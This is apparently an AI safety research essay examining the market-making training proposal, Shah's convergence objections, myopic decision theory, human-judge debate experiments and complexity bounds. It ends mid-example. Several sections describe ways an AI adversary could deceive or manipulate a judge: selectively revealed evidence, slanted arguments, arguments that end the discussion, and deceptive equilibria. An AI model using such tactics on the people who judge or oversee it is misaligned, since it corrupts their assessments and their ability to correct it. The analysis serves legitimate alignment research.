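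The comparison with other schemes shows that market making is no worse off, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce a myopic model. Only his claim about enforcement would favour market making, and it is still a conjecture.

Myopia also doesn't prevent one-sided arguments. A myopic adversary gives all the information that pushes the forecast in its chosen direction and has an incentive to withhold whatever pushes the other way. In the lease example, citing clauses 12 and 31 together would have moved the forecast from 0.30 to 0.45 and earned 0.15. Citing clause 12 alone moved it to 0.70 and earned 0.40, and citing clause 31 in the next round moved it back to 0.45 and earned another 0.25. The adversary doesn't have to plan this, because it takes the larger reward in the first round and the correction is then the best move left.

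### Scoring arguments after the last one

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh deal with one-sided arguments by scoring them only after every argument has been made. In their example, an event has a probability of 0.1. One piece of evidence raises it to 0.4, and adding a second piece lowers it to 0.2. A seller knows both pieces and can choose what to tell a buyer.

The first piece is misleading but not false. After hearing it, the buyer should expect a two-thirds chance that the second piece would raise the probability to 0.5 and a one-third chance that it would lower it to 0.2. These average to 0.4, which is the correct estimate given what the buyer knows, but the seller already knows that 0.2 is right. A buyer who suspected the seller of choosing what to show might treat silence about the second piece as a bad sign and settle below 0.4. The example leaves out this suspicion.

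The buyer wants an accurate forecast, measured by the log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. Suppose a piece of evidence moves the forecast from a to b, and the buyer scores it at a moment when they put the probability at r. The expected gain is:

gain = r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report only the gain for the case in which the event happens, but the comparison has the same result when both outcomes are included. If the buyer scores the misleading piece immediately, r is 0.4 and the gain is 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405, or about 0.31. If the seller reveals both pieces together, r is 0.2 and the gain is 0.04. A seller who is paid immediately will therefore withhold the second piece.

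If the buyer waits for both pieces of evidence before paying, the misleading one earns 0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.405, or about −0.05. The correction, which moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.2, earns 0.09. The total is 0.04, the same as the seller would get for revealing both at once. Under this rule, splitting the evidence can't raise the total payment, because each intermediate forecast's score is added once and subtracted once. Payment by distance would give 0.30 for the misleading piece and 0.20 for the correction.

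In the lease run, with the judge's answer of 0.50 as r, this would give the adversary nothing for clause 12, 0.082 for clause 31 and 0.005 for the landlord's email. Each reward equals the drop in the predictor's loss after that argument. The adversary would therefore be rewarded for making the predictor more accurate, not just for changing its prediction.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the general form of this rule the marginal value mechanism. If dₙ is what the person would choose after n pieces of information, U is how good a choice really is for them, and cₙ is the cost of the nth piece, then the reward for that piece is:

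Rₙ = E[U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁) | all the information revealed] − cₙ

The mechanism is presented as a generalisation of market making, but on a yes-or-no forecast it pays the adversary quite differently from Hubinger's rule, as clause 12 shows.

The theorem that only the first copy of the model contributes anything in equilibrium depends on the idea of an "inextensible" message. New information extends what came before if the person, having heard all of it, values the new information at zero or more after costs. A message is inextensible if nothing extends it, or if every extension has a reply that leaves the whole sequence inextensible again. The idea comes from debate, where the first debater looks for an argument that can survive any rebuttal.

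In the example, the misleading piece is not inextensible, because the correction extends it and nothing answers the correction. The two pieces together are inextensible. If presenting them carries no penalty, the first copy does best by sending both in one message, which earns 0.04. If it sent only the misleading piece, the next copy would add the correction and the first copy would end up with −0.05.

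The theorem also shows that the first copy sends the inextensible message that the person values most on reading it, before any other copy has spoken. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove this by working backwards. If no later copy can gain by speaking, they all stay silent, and the first copy's reward is the value of its message.

That message may still not be the best one available, as their counterexample with the penalty of 100 shows. They hope to prove that the person can never lose more than the cost of defending the right information. In the counterexample, the person loses one unit, but this guarantee would allow a loss of up to 100, so it would be useful only where good arguments cost little to defend. A lease might be such a case, since one quotation from clause 31 answers a bad reading of clause 12.

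The mechanism also gives up some of what Hubinger wanted from myopia. The reward for a message now depends on what later copies add, so a copy has to predict their replies to know what its own message is worth. Each copy still cares about the reward for only one message, which could be called per-step myopia. But a developer who tried to enforce myopia by looking for any sign of planning ahead would find plenty in a copy behaving exactly as this rule rewards. Late scoring also puts more weight on the judge's final opinion, so a false but convincing last argument distorts the reward for every argument before it.

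### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

All of these rules rely on a person whose beliefs decide the payments. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs neither a judge nor a known outcome. It is meant for questions whose answers may never be known, such as whether a policy had a certain effect. Participants arrive one at a time, and each makes a forecast based on the earlier forecasts and their own private information. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from a to b earns the log-score gain given above, with the last forecast as r.

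Paying people to agree with a later forecaster can encourage exaggeration. On the log score, two people who both say 0.90 get −0.33, while two people who both say 0.50 get −0.69. A participant therefore has an incentive to pull later forecasts towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues weaken this incentive by paying the last few participants a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is several places away from it. The final forecaster has the private information of all the people in between, which removes most of the effect of one false report. The largest shift a participant can expect to cause in the final forecast shrinks by a constant factor with each additional person. With enough people in between, anyone who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

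The proof assumes rational participants who start from the same prior beliefs. It also assumes that their pieces of information are independent given the true answer, and that nobody's information is too weak or too strong. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the same number, though they would earn nothing. The paper is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues name empirical tests as the most important next step.

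The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes their design as a way of scoring people against their peers, not as a market in the usual sense. It is more sceptical about an ordinary prediction market that settles at its own closing price, which it regards as a bubble with no fundamental value. Traders in such a market would be guessing the price at which other traders will stop. The survey does mention a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers settled the bets at the final prices. But the traders had thought they were in a normal market, so their accuracy is no evidence that a self-resolving one would work.

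Market making is partly self-resolving, because the adversary's reward in nearly every round comes from the predictor's next forecast. It still needs the judge's answer to correct a predictor whose forecasts are stable but wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues can do without a judge because each new participant brings independent information. Copies of a single model mostly share the same information and errors, so adding more of them before the final forecast would do little to correct a mistake.

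## Whether the prediction settles

Market making aims for a state in which the predictor's first forecast already matches the judge's final answer and the adversary earns nothing. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah, who then wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that training would reach that state. He argued that the adversary could do better by varying its arguments at random. The predictor wouldn't know which arguments the judge would hear, so it couldn't forecast the judge's answer exactly. Each new argument would then move the forecast and earn the adversary a reward.

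Shah thought that training might never settle if, for every answer the judge might give, including the true one, the adversary can say something that would lead the judge to a different answer. Each time the predictor learned to allow for one line of argument, the adversary might switch to another. Under the same condition, training might instead settle, but only with an adversary that chooses among its arguments at random, so that the predictor gives the true answer only some of the time.

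### A thousand coins

Shah illustrated the problem with an example in which the question is how many of a large number of coin flips came up heads. The predictor and the adversary can see every coin, but the judge sees only those the adversary reveals, one per round. At the end, the judge estimates the total by adding half the number of unknown coins to the number of known heads. This rule is sensible if the coins are fair and the adversary picks which ones to reveal at random.

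Shah gave no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 coins, 620 of them heads, and the adversary reveals ten. Before any reveal, the judge would answer 500. Each revealed head raises that answer by 0.5, because the coin had counted as half a head, and each revealed tail lowers it by 0.5. After ten reveals, the 990 unknown coins contribute 495, so the judge's answer is 495 plus the number of heads revealed. Ten random picks include 6.2 heads on average, so the expected answer is 501.2.

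The predictor has access to the true count of 620, but its loss depends on what the judge will say, so its best opening forecast is 501.2, which allows for an average gain of 0.12 per reveal (0.62 × 0.5 − 0.38 × 0.5) over ten rounds. When the adversary reveals a head, the judge's estimate rises by 0.5 instead of 0.12, so the forecast rises by 0.38. When it reveals a tail, the forecast falls by 0.62. If the first three coins are a head, a tail and a head, the forecast runs 501.20, 501.58, 500.96, 501.34. (These figures ignore the slight change in the odds as coins leave the pool.) The average move is 0.47, so the adversary earns about 4.7 in total. With a very large number of fair coins, about half would be heads, the expected change per reveal would be close to zero, and each move would approach the 0.5 that Shah gave.

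More training wouldn't stop this, because the predictor makes the best possible forecast in every round, and the coins give no information about which one the adversary will pick next.

The judge's answer is about 119 too low because the transcript is too short. Even if the adversary revealed ten heads, the judge would say only 505. A separate problem is that the prediction never stops moving, because the adversary is unpredictable. Here it moves by only half a coin in 500, which any reasonable convergence test would ignore. The movement would matter much more for a yes-or-no question where different arguments would lead the judge to opposite answers and the transcript has room for only one argument. The predictor's best forecast would then depend on how often the adversary uses each argument.

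### Taking the predictor as given

If the transcript has room for every coin, the adversary is meant to reveal them all and the predictor to answer 620 from the start. Shah argued that the adversary could instead reveal a random coin with some probability and otherwise say nothing. A predictor that had adapted to this strategy as well as it could would still be uncertain in each round, so the adversary would expect a reward every time. Even an adversary that cared only about its immediate reward would prefer this to earning zero.

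Hubinger replied that this adversary isn't myopic in the sense he means. His adversary chooses the best argument against the predictor as it currently is, while Shah's also considers how its own habits influenced what the predictor learned earlier. Against a predictor that answers 620 and doesn't change its answer, Hubinger's adversary would expect no gain from any argument, so it would have no reason to prefer silence.

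The disagreement follows a division in decision theory that philosophers usually explain with Newcomb's problem. Someone can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Before they choose, a being that can predict their choice puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects them to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects them to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and the transparent box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million there.

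The predictor's forecast is like the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, since it is already in place when the adversary speaks. A causal adversary ignores how the forecast came about. An evidential adversary reasons that unpredictable adversaries tend to face uncertain predictors, which are easier to move. Hubinger wants an adversary that reasons causally and cares only about the present step. He thought a short-sighted model could still be deceptive if it reasoned evidentially, but not if it was fully causal.

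### What training would produce

Shah then asked how developers would train such a model. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more likely, because it at least creates no incentive against this kind of myopia. He said developers would also have to check the model's reasoning during training to get any guarantee, and that it was unknown whether this would work. Shah replied that he expected the training to fail. He guessed that the scheme would not converge to the truth about the coins even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration.

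A short calculation that neither of them made suggests he was right about the coins, even if the adversary reasons exactly as Hubinger wants. The adversary can see the coins, so it can choose whether to reveal a head or a tail. Suppose there are again ten reveals, and the predictor assigns the same probability of heads to each one.

| Expected chance of a head | Opening forecast | Move if the adversary reveals a head | Move if it reveals a tail |
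|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 495.0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 500.0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 62% | 501.2 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 505.0 | 0 | −1.00 |

An adversary that treats the predictor as fixed will reveal whichever side the predictor expects less. If the predictor has learned to expect heads, a tail moves its forecast by 1. Once the adversary switches to tails, the predictor learns to open at 495, and then a head moves the forecast by 1. The random picks in Shah's example wouldn't last either, because if the predictor expects 62% heads, tails move the forecast more. The models can settle only when heads and tails are equally likely, and then every reveal moves the forecast by 0.5. The adversary doesn't have to reason about its own unpredictability to reach this point. The opening forecast is then 500, the same as the judge's answer without an adversary.

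The same reasoning applies beyond coins. Once the predictor has learned to allow for the adversary's usual argument, the adversary earns more reward from any other argument that would leave the judge with a different final belief. The adversary can keep using the same argument only if all the available arguments lead to the same final belief.

Hubinger answered in the discussion that an argument that misleads the judge does no lasting damage if a later one undoes it. Shah had imagined an adversary that wants to mislead a judge about the sum of 100 numbers. It claims to have sampled two at random, 20 and 30, which suggests a total of 2,500, when it actually picked two of the largest and the true sum is about 1,000. Hubinger thought that some further argument would probably correct the judge, and that the adversary would then gain nothing from the trick because it no longer changed the final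 answer. Shah objected that this works only if the transcript has room for all the arguments.

A question about a single coin supports both of them. Suppose the coin is heads, and the judge answers 1 after seeing it and 0.5 otherwise. With one round, the models settle when the adversary reveals the coin half the time, and the best forecast is 0.75. With two rounds, the opening forecast is 0.875, and with five it is about 0.98. Each extra round halves the error because it gives the adversary another chance to reveal the coin, and over many rounds it almost certainly will. So random silence does little harm when there are many more rounds than relevant facts, which is not the case with ten rounds for a thousand coins.

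### Learners that face a predictor

Some research on reinforcement learning is relevant to what training would produce. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners whose environment responds to their general policy as well as to their individual actions. In their example, other drivers who know that a driverless car rarely takes risks cut in front of it more often, so careful driving brings less reward once the car is known for it.

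"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves a result about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and favour the actions with the highest estimates. If such a learner keeps exploring, it can settle only on a policy whose every action is the best available when the environment expects that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. The learner therefore ends up acting as causal decision theory recommends, even though it wasn't designed to reason about causes. This is encouraging for Hubinger because ordinary training may produce the kind of adversary he wants.

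The next case is less encouraging. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. The only stable policy is to pick either city with equal probability. The adversary is in a similar position, because it does best with an argument the predictor doesn't expect. Bell and colleagues found that the result depends on how the learner chooses its actions:

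- A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from occasional random exploration, can never settle, because it never mixes the two cities evenly.
- A learner whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates did reliably settle in simulations of a lopsided version of the problem, where the stable policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. But this worked only if it became more decisive slowly enough.

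Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even the smoother learner provably fails to settle. The only stable policy mixes the actions evenly, but a learner close to that policy tends to drift away from it. Both kinds of learner also kept oscillating in simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The researchers suspect that neither ever settles but could not prove it.

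These were simple learners with a table of values. Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods, which Hubinger had in mind, to later work. I expect basic policy gradient methods to behave similarly, since they also reward an argument according to how it did against the current predictor. Other learners may behave differently. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes an idealised agent that learns only from the rewards it actually receives, and in problems where the environment predicts the agent, its choices generally agree with evidential decision theory.

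Developers could try to change the learner, but the available changes have drawbacks. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly instead of learning the value of single actions. An adversary that evaluated whole policies could discover that being unpredictable increases its reward, which is the evidential reasoning that Hubinger wanted to exclude.

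*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* instead makes the agent more short-sighted. The post cites Krueger and colleagues, who found that rewarding a model only for the present step doesn't fully remove its incentive to act for later ones. It also argues that ordinary causal reasoning isn't myopic enough, since a causal agent will still deceive people when the deception works through cause and effect. Its alternative, "lonely" causal decision theory, has the agent assume that its action can't influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones.

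This might suit the predictor, whose job is to forecast, but it seems a poor fit for the adversary, which is rewarded for influencing others. The post concedes that such an agent couldn't even ask a person to open a door, because it wouldn't expect the request to make a difference. If the adversary regarded the predictor and the judge as agents, it would be indifferent between all its arguments.

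### Why debate is easier to analyse

Shah thought market making was hard to analyse partly because the adversary has no well-posed problem to optimise. The standard model of a single learner is a Markov decision process, in which fixed rules determine the reward and new situation that follow each action, and the learner maximises its total reward over time. The adversary doesn't fit this model. It faces a predictor that is also learning, so the rules keep changing, and it is supposed to ignore future rewards, even though each argument stays in the transcript and affects its situation in the next round.

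*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) addresses the first of these difficulties in general terms. If the other agents don't change, a learner can treat them as part of its environment, and the usual theory applies exactly. When all the agents learn at once, that condition is "false by construction".

Market making isn't a standard two-player game either. In such a game, each player has one payoff for the whole game and will accept a loss in one round for a larger gain in another, but the adversary must not make that trade. We could treat the adversary in each round as a separate player, as the coin calculation effectively does, but the game then has many players whose interests partly conflict. Even the predictor and the adversary aren't exact opponents, since the adversary gained from the clause 12 argument in the lease example without the predictor losing anything. In games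 like this, repeatedly improving the players' policies can lead to a cycle instead of a fixed point.

Debate is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Shah thought it should be possible to prove that a model trained by debating itself converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Julia Robinson proved a related result in 1951 about fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's past behaviour. She found that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average behaviour converges to equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this can fail in other games.

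Robinson's theorem doesn't cover large neural networks arguing in ordinary language, and average behaviour can converge while the current models keep changing. Whether the prediction settles also depends on the kind of equilibrium the debate has. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that an earlier protocol, designed to cope with arguments whose flaws are hard to locate, gave guarantees only on average and only for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Its own protocol restores worst-case guarantees for equilibria in dominant strategies, meaning strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. A debater with such a strategy doesn't have to guess what its opponent has learned or keep adapting to it.

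Market making has no comparable result for Hubinger's payment rule. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove what form an equilibrium takes under their own scoring rule, but they don't prove that training would reach it.

Shah said he might write simple code to see what happens in the coin example, but no simulation of it seems to have been published since. Gho and colleagues prompted existing models and never trained the two against each other, so their experiments don't settle the question. The models' forecasts could converge within a run even if an adversary that was still learning would have found a way to keep them moving. The coin example would be easy to test because it needs no language model and a line of code can replace the judge.

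## Whether a settled prediction is true

Even if training settles and the predictor's first forecast matches the judge's final answer, that answer may be wrong. Shah liked the simplicity of looking for the point at which people stop changing their minds, but he warned that they might not have the correct answer at that point.

This could happen in the lease example. Suppose a local statute makes clause 31 void, so the tenant can leave after six months. The adversary cites the statute, but the judge believes that a signed contract always binds, and no argument changes that. The judge's final probability for "yes" is 0.10. A predictor that applies the statute and answers 0.95 gets a loss of 2.70, while one that answers 0.10 gets 0.33, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the predictor away from the correct answer. The forecast is steady, the judge agrees with it and the adversary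 gets no reward, so the developers see what they would see if training had worked.

### Falsehoods that survive every reply

*AI safety via market making* lists "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince the judge more than true ones, among the weaknesses that market making inherits from debate. In the comments, Hubinger added that a false argument might still win after the judge had heard every possible counterargument.

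Hubinger thinks market making probably does somewhat better than debate because it considers more positions, though he said he didn't believe this very strongly. A debate on how soon the tenant can leave might set "after a year" against "not before the lease ends", even if the right answer is "after six months". In market making, the adversary can argue for any answer that would move the forecast, so a settled prediction has to withstand all of them. The advantage disappears on yes-or-no questions, where a debate already covers both answers. It also doesn't help when the judge hears the true position and rejects it, as in the case of the statute.

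He also hopes that cross-examination could expose an adversary that says things it knows to be false. It would reveal much less if the adversary shares the judge's mistaken belief.

### Arguments that end the discussion

A commenter named Ofer described a more direct failure, in which the adversary's first argument could push the judge's answer as far as possible from the forecast and also make the judge stop reading. In the lease example, the forecast starts at 0.30, so an argument that made the judge certain of "yes" would give the adversary a loss of −0.70, the lowest possible. Later arguments would have no effect because the judge would never see them. The forecast would stay at 1 and pass any convergence test, and the judge's final answer would match it.

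If the adversary instead has such an argument for each answer, it earns more with the argument for "no" once the predictor opens at 1. As with the coins, the two models can settle only when the adversary uses each argument half the time. The opening forecast is then 0.50 on every question, regardless of the facts.

Ofer later noted that the problem seems to apply to debate in general. Developers could prevent the literal version by making the judge read everything. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with people judging written debates. Each turn stayed on the screen for a minimum time, and participants had to mark every turn as read before they could vote. The researchers also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. But people can still read every word after they have made up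 their minds. An early argument that persuaded the judge to treat all later objections as tricks would do nearly as much damage as one that made the judge stop reading.

Another commenter imagined a message that makes the judge run out of the room. Someone replied that, as they understood the scheme, the judge sees nothing until the forecasts have converged. The commenter answered that the predictor might still forecast that a judge would leave, and its forecast would then stop changing. The judge's real answer could then correct the predictor only if the real judge would have stayed.

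### Selective evidence

In Shah's example, the adversary deceives the judge by passing off 20 and 30 as a random sample of the 100 numbers. Hubinger suggested two arguments the adversary could make later that could undo the deception. It could recommend a checking procedure that would reliably lead the judge to the right total, or it could report that the predictor's output is "no" when asked whether the judge should accept the sampling argument. The second argument requires the judge to trust the predictor on a question the judge can't check.

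Even if a correction exists, the adversary may earn more from a different argument. Suppose the judge estimates the total by multiplying the average of the numbers shown so far by 100, and the forecast follows the judge's current estimate. After 20 and 30 are shown, the estimate is 2,500. Revealing ten typical numbers with an average of 9 would lower it to 1,167, fairly close to the true total of about 1,000. Revealing ten of the smallest numbers, with an average of 2, would lower it to 583. The adversary earns more by overcorrecting, because the small numbers move the estimate by 1,917 and the typical ones by only 1,333.

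A more suspicious judge would be harder to fool. If none of the numbers can be negative, seeing 20 and 30 proves only that the total is at least 50, however the adversary picked them. But a judge who reasons this way learns very little from each argument and won't get near 1,000 until the adversary has revealed nearly all the numbers.

### A question from 1690

Some questions take people much longer to think through than any question in training. One commenter asked what the predictor would do with them, and compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have thought about that question for centuries, and in the commenter's view they are still far from reflective equilibrium. For instance, they don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading where speech is free. Much of what they have learned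 came from living in democracies, experience that no adversary in 1690 could have cited.

Whether a settled prediction is true depends partly on the stopping rule. With a fixed number of rounds, the predictor would forecast the judge's opinion after, say, ten arguments. The commenter thought that opinion might be essentially random, since it would depend on the judge's background beliefs, knowledge and psychology. These factors would matter less if judges stayed uncertain until they had thought the question through, but most people find that hard.

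The alternative is to run the loop until the forecast converges and throw out any question that takes too long. The predictor would then train only on questions whose forecasts converge fairly quickly, and developers would have to hope that it extrapolates to slower ones. They might also mistake some slow questions for quick ones, since a convergence test like the one Gho and colleagues used can stop the loop while the forecast is still climbing.

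Hubinger replied that convergence was the rule he had in mind. He couldn't say what a trained model would do with a slower question, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. He thought the best available approach was to assume that training favours simple models, find the simplest one that fits the training data, and work out how it would behave on new questions. He said this kind of analysis generally predicts a deceptive model, or at least an unintended one.

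The commenter was worried about urgent decisions that people can't postpone, such as whether to support an AI-based system of government or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence trying to extort their resources. Hubinger guessed that if developers simply scaled up current methods, the model would try to trick the people asking. If it wasn't deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd proxy. If it did forecast the judge's view after some number of steps, he doubted that it would have a fixed cutoff and thought it might average over many possible stopping points, with longer runs exponentially less likely.

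Such an average gives a good answer only if the long runs have enough weight. Suppose a judge would stay at 0.20 for fifty rounds and then move permanently to 0.90. If the average run lasts ten rounds, fewer than 1% of runs last past round fifty, and the forecast is 0.205. If the average run lasts 100 rounds, 61% do, and the forecast is 0.62.

For decisions like these, Hubinger thought people should ideally avoid locking anything in while they are still working things out, though he conceded that this might not be possible. He also hoped that more capable AI would help, if someone finds a way to make it honestly report what it knows. He proposed market making as a good target for training and didn't claim to have solved how models generalise.

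### Whether AI arguments bring people closer to the truth

How serious these objections are depends on how people respond to arguments from AI, which several experiments have measured. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They chose 34 judges with mainstream views on the disease and 34 with skeptical views from 650 candidates. The judges stated an answer and their confidence, took part in a three-round exchange with GPT-4o, and then answered again. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model debated the claim. In another 448, which the researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

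| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The paper's headline figure of 15.2 points is the gap between mainstream judges' final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. For skeptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

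Debate was most useful for protecting beliefs that were already correct. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among judges who started out wrong, the share who changed to the right answer didn't differ significantly between debate and consultancy at any level of initial confidence.

The consultancy results are relevant to market making because its judge also hears one-sided arguments, at least in the early rounds. When the consultant correctly argued against a judge's initial answer, 74.7% of judges changed to the correct answer. When the consultant was wrong, 50.7% of judges gave up a correct answer. True arguments were more persuasive than false ones, but not by a wide margin. If an adversary always argued against the judge's current answer with these same success rates, about 60% of judges would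 be right in the long run, roughly the same as at the start. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the judges forget every earlier argument. In the debates, where judges heard both sides together, 70% ended up right.

Market making also trains the predictor to match the judge's stated probability, so the judge's overconfidence matters as well as accuracy. Rahman and colleagues evaluated judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after debate the judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that, and a predictor that matched them perfectly would be overconfident too.

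Newer work finds a similar advantage for debate with stronger models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Consultancy again produced no improvement. The participants were spread over five experiments, so each result depends on only roughly a hundred people.

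In one experiment, Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. A predictor would have to generalise similarly, since it must forecast people's considered views on questions no judge has heard argued.

### Slanted arguments

In these studies, the researchers asked the models to argue persuasively but didn't tell them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one side exploits them. They wrote debates about detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to use a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts by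 an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The researchers tested each manipulated debate on six language models and generated it again if it didn't move at least one model's verdict in the intended direction, or if it moved any in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore apply to techniques that had already worked on a model, and a random sample of slanted writing would probably have less effect. But an adversary in market making selects arguments in much the same way, by trying them out on the predictor and keeping the one with the largest effect. Training could make this search far more thorough than the one Liu and colleagues ran. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical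 problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

The order of arguments can also matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions before a model judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. If people respond in the same way, there may be no single belief that a judge would hold after hearing every relevant argument, because the same arguments in a different order could lead to a different belief.

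The same experiments give some support to the idea that lying is harder. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had consistently endorsed beforehand, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite positions higher in quality. An adversary has to argue for whichever side moves the forecast, so it might be less effective when it argues against its own view. That would help only if its view is correct, which the experiments couldn't check because the questions were subjective and had no answer key.

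Developers could also replace the single judge with a panel. In the 2026 experiments, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. The predictor could learn to forecast such a vote instead of one person's answer. Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ between judges, but not a mistake that most of the panel shares, such as believing that signed contracts are always binding.

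These experiments all stopped after three rounds or stages of argument, so none continued until no argument could change the judge's mind. They show that a short two-sided exchange often improves people's answers, but a judge who reached that equilibrium might do better or worse.

### Forecasting a considered answer

Market making also requires a model that can forecast what people will conclude. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exchanges their human judges had read, and after debates its verdicts matched the judges' 67.9% of the time. The model and the people were each right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The model's verdicts therefore reflected something about how people respond, but still differed from theirs on nearly a third of the claims.

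The researchers then gave the model a description of each judge, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, this raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. After debate, in which they hear both sides, agreement stayed about the same, at 66.1%. This is mildly encouraging for market making, since a considered answer should depend less on who gives it.

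With these descriptions, the model's own accuracy after debate rose to between 77% and 79%, well above that of the people it was imitating. It became better at judging the claims but not at forecasting the judges, and market making rewards only the forecasting. GPT-4o had no training for this task, and a predictor trained on thousands of human answers would probably do better. But GPT-4o was given the arguments, whereas a deployed predictor is given only the question and must anticipate both the arguments and the judge's response to them.

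## How hard a question a limited judge can settle

The judges in those experiments could read everything the models wrote. For a hard question, the full argument for an answer may be too long for anyone to read, so the judge has to decide from a small part of it. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, can be used to measure how hard a question a scheme lets such a judge settle. Irving and colleagues introduced this method for debate, and Shah and Hubinger used it in their arguments about market making.

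This section uses six classes of yes-or-no problems. "Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of the question's length, n, such as n² or n³. "Exponential" means a quantity like 2ⁿ, which grows much faster than any polynomial as n increases.

- **P**: a program can find the answer in polynomial time.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.
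- **PSPACE**: a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP**: a program can find the answer in exponential time.
- **NEXP**: every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.
- **R**: some program always reaches the right answer eventually, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class contains all the ones above it.

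Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program and give the models unlimited computing power, so the only remaining limit is the judge's feedback. A judge that answers alone can settle questions in P, and a judge that checks a proof supplied by a model can settle questions in NP. Letting an opponent attack the proof extends the range a step further, as does each additional reply, and a polynomial number of turns extends it to PSPACE. Whether the first player can win a turn-limited game of Go is a PSPACE problem.

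*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extends the method to other schemes. Hubinger says that a scheme accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. The judge only has to know that training reached the optimum, and doesn't have to be able to check the answer.

### Adding up a list

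Shah's example was a list of N numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. Suppose the list is 3, 14, 8, 20, 5, 11, 7, 12, which adds up to 80, and a dishonest debater claims the total is 90. The debater must say what each half of the list adds up to. The opponent then picks a half whose stated sum is wrong, and the debater must split that half the same way.

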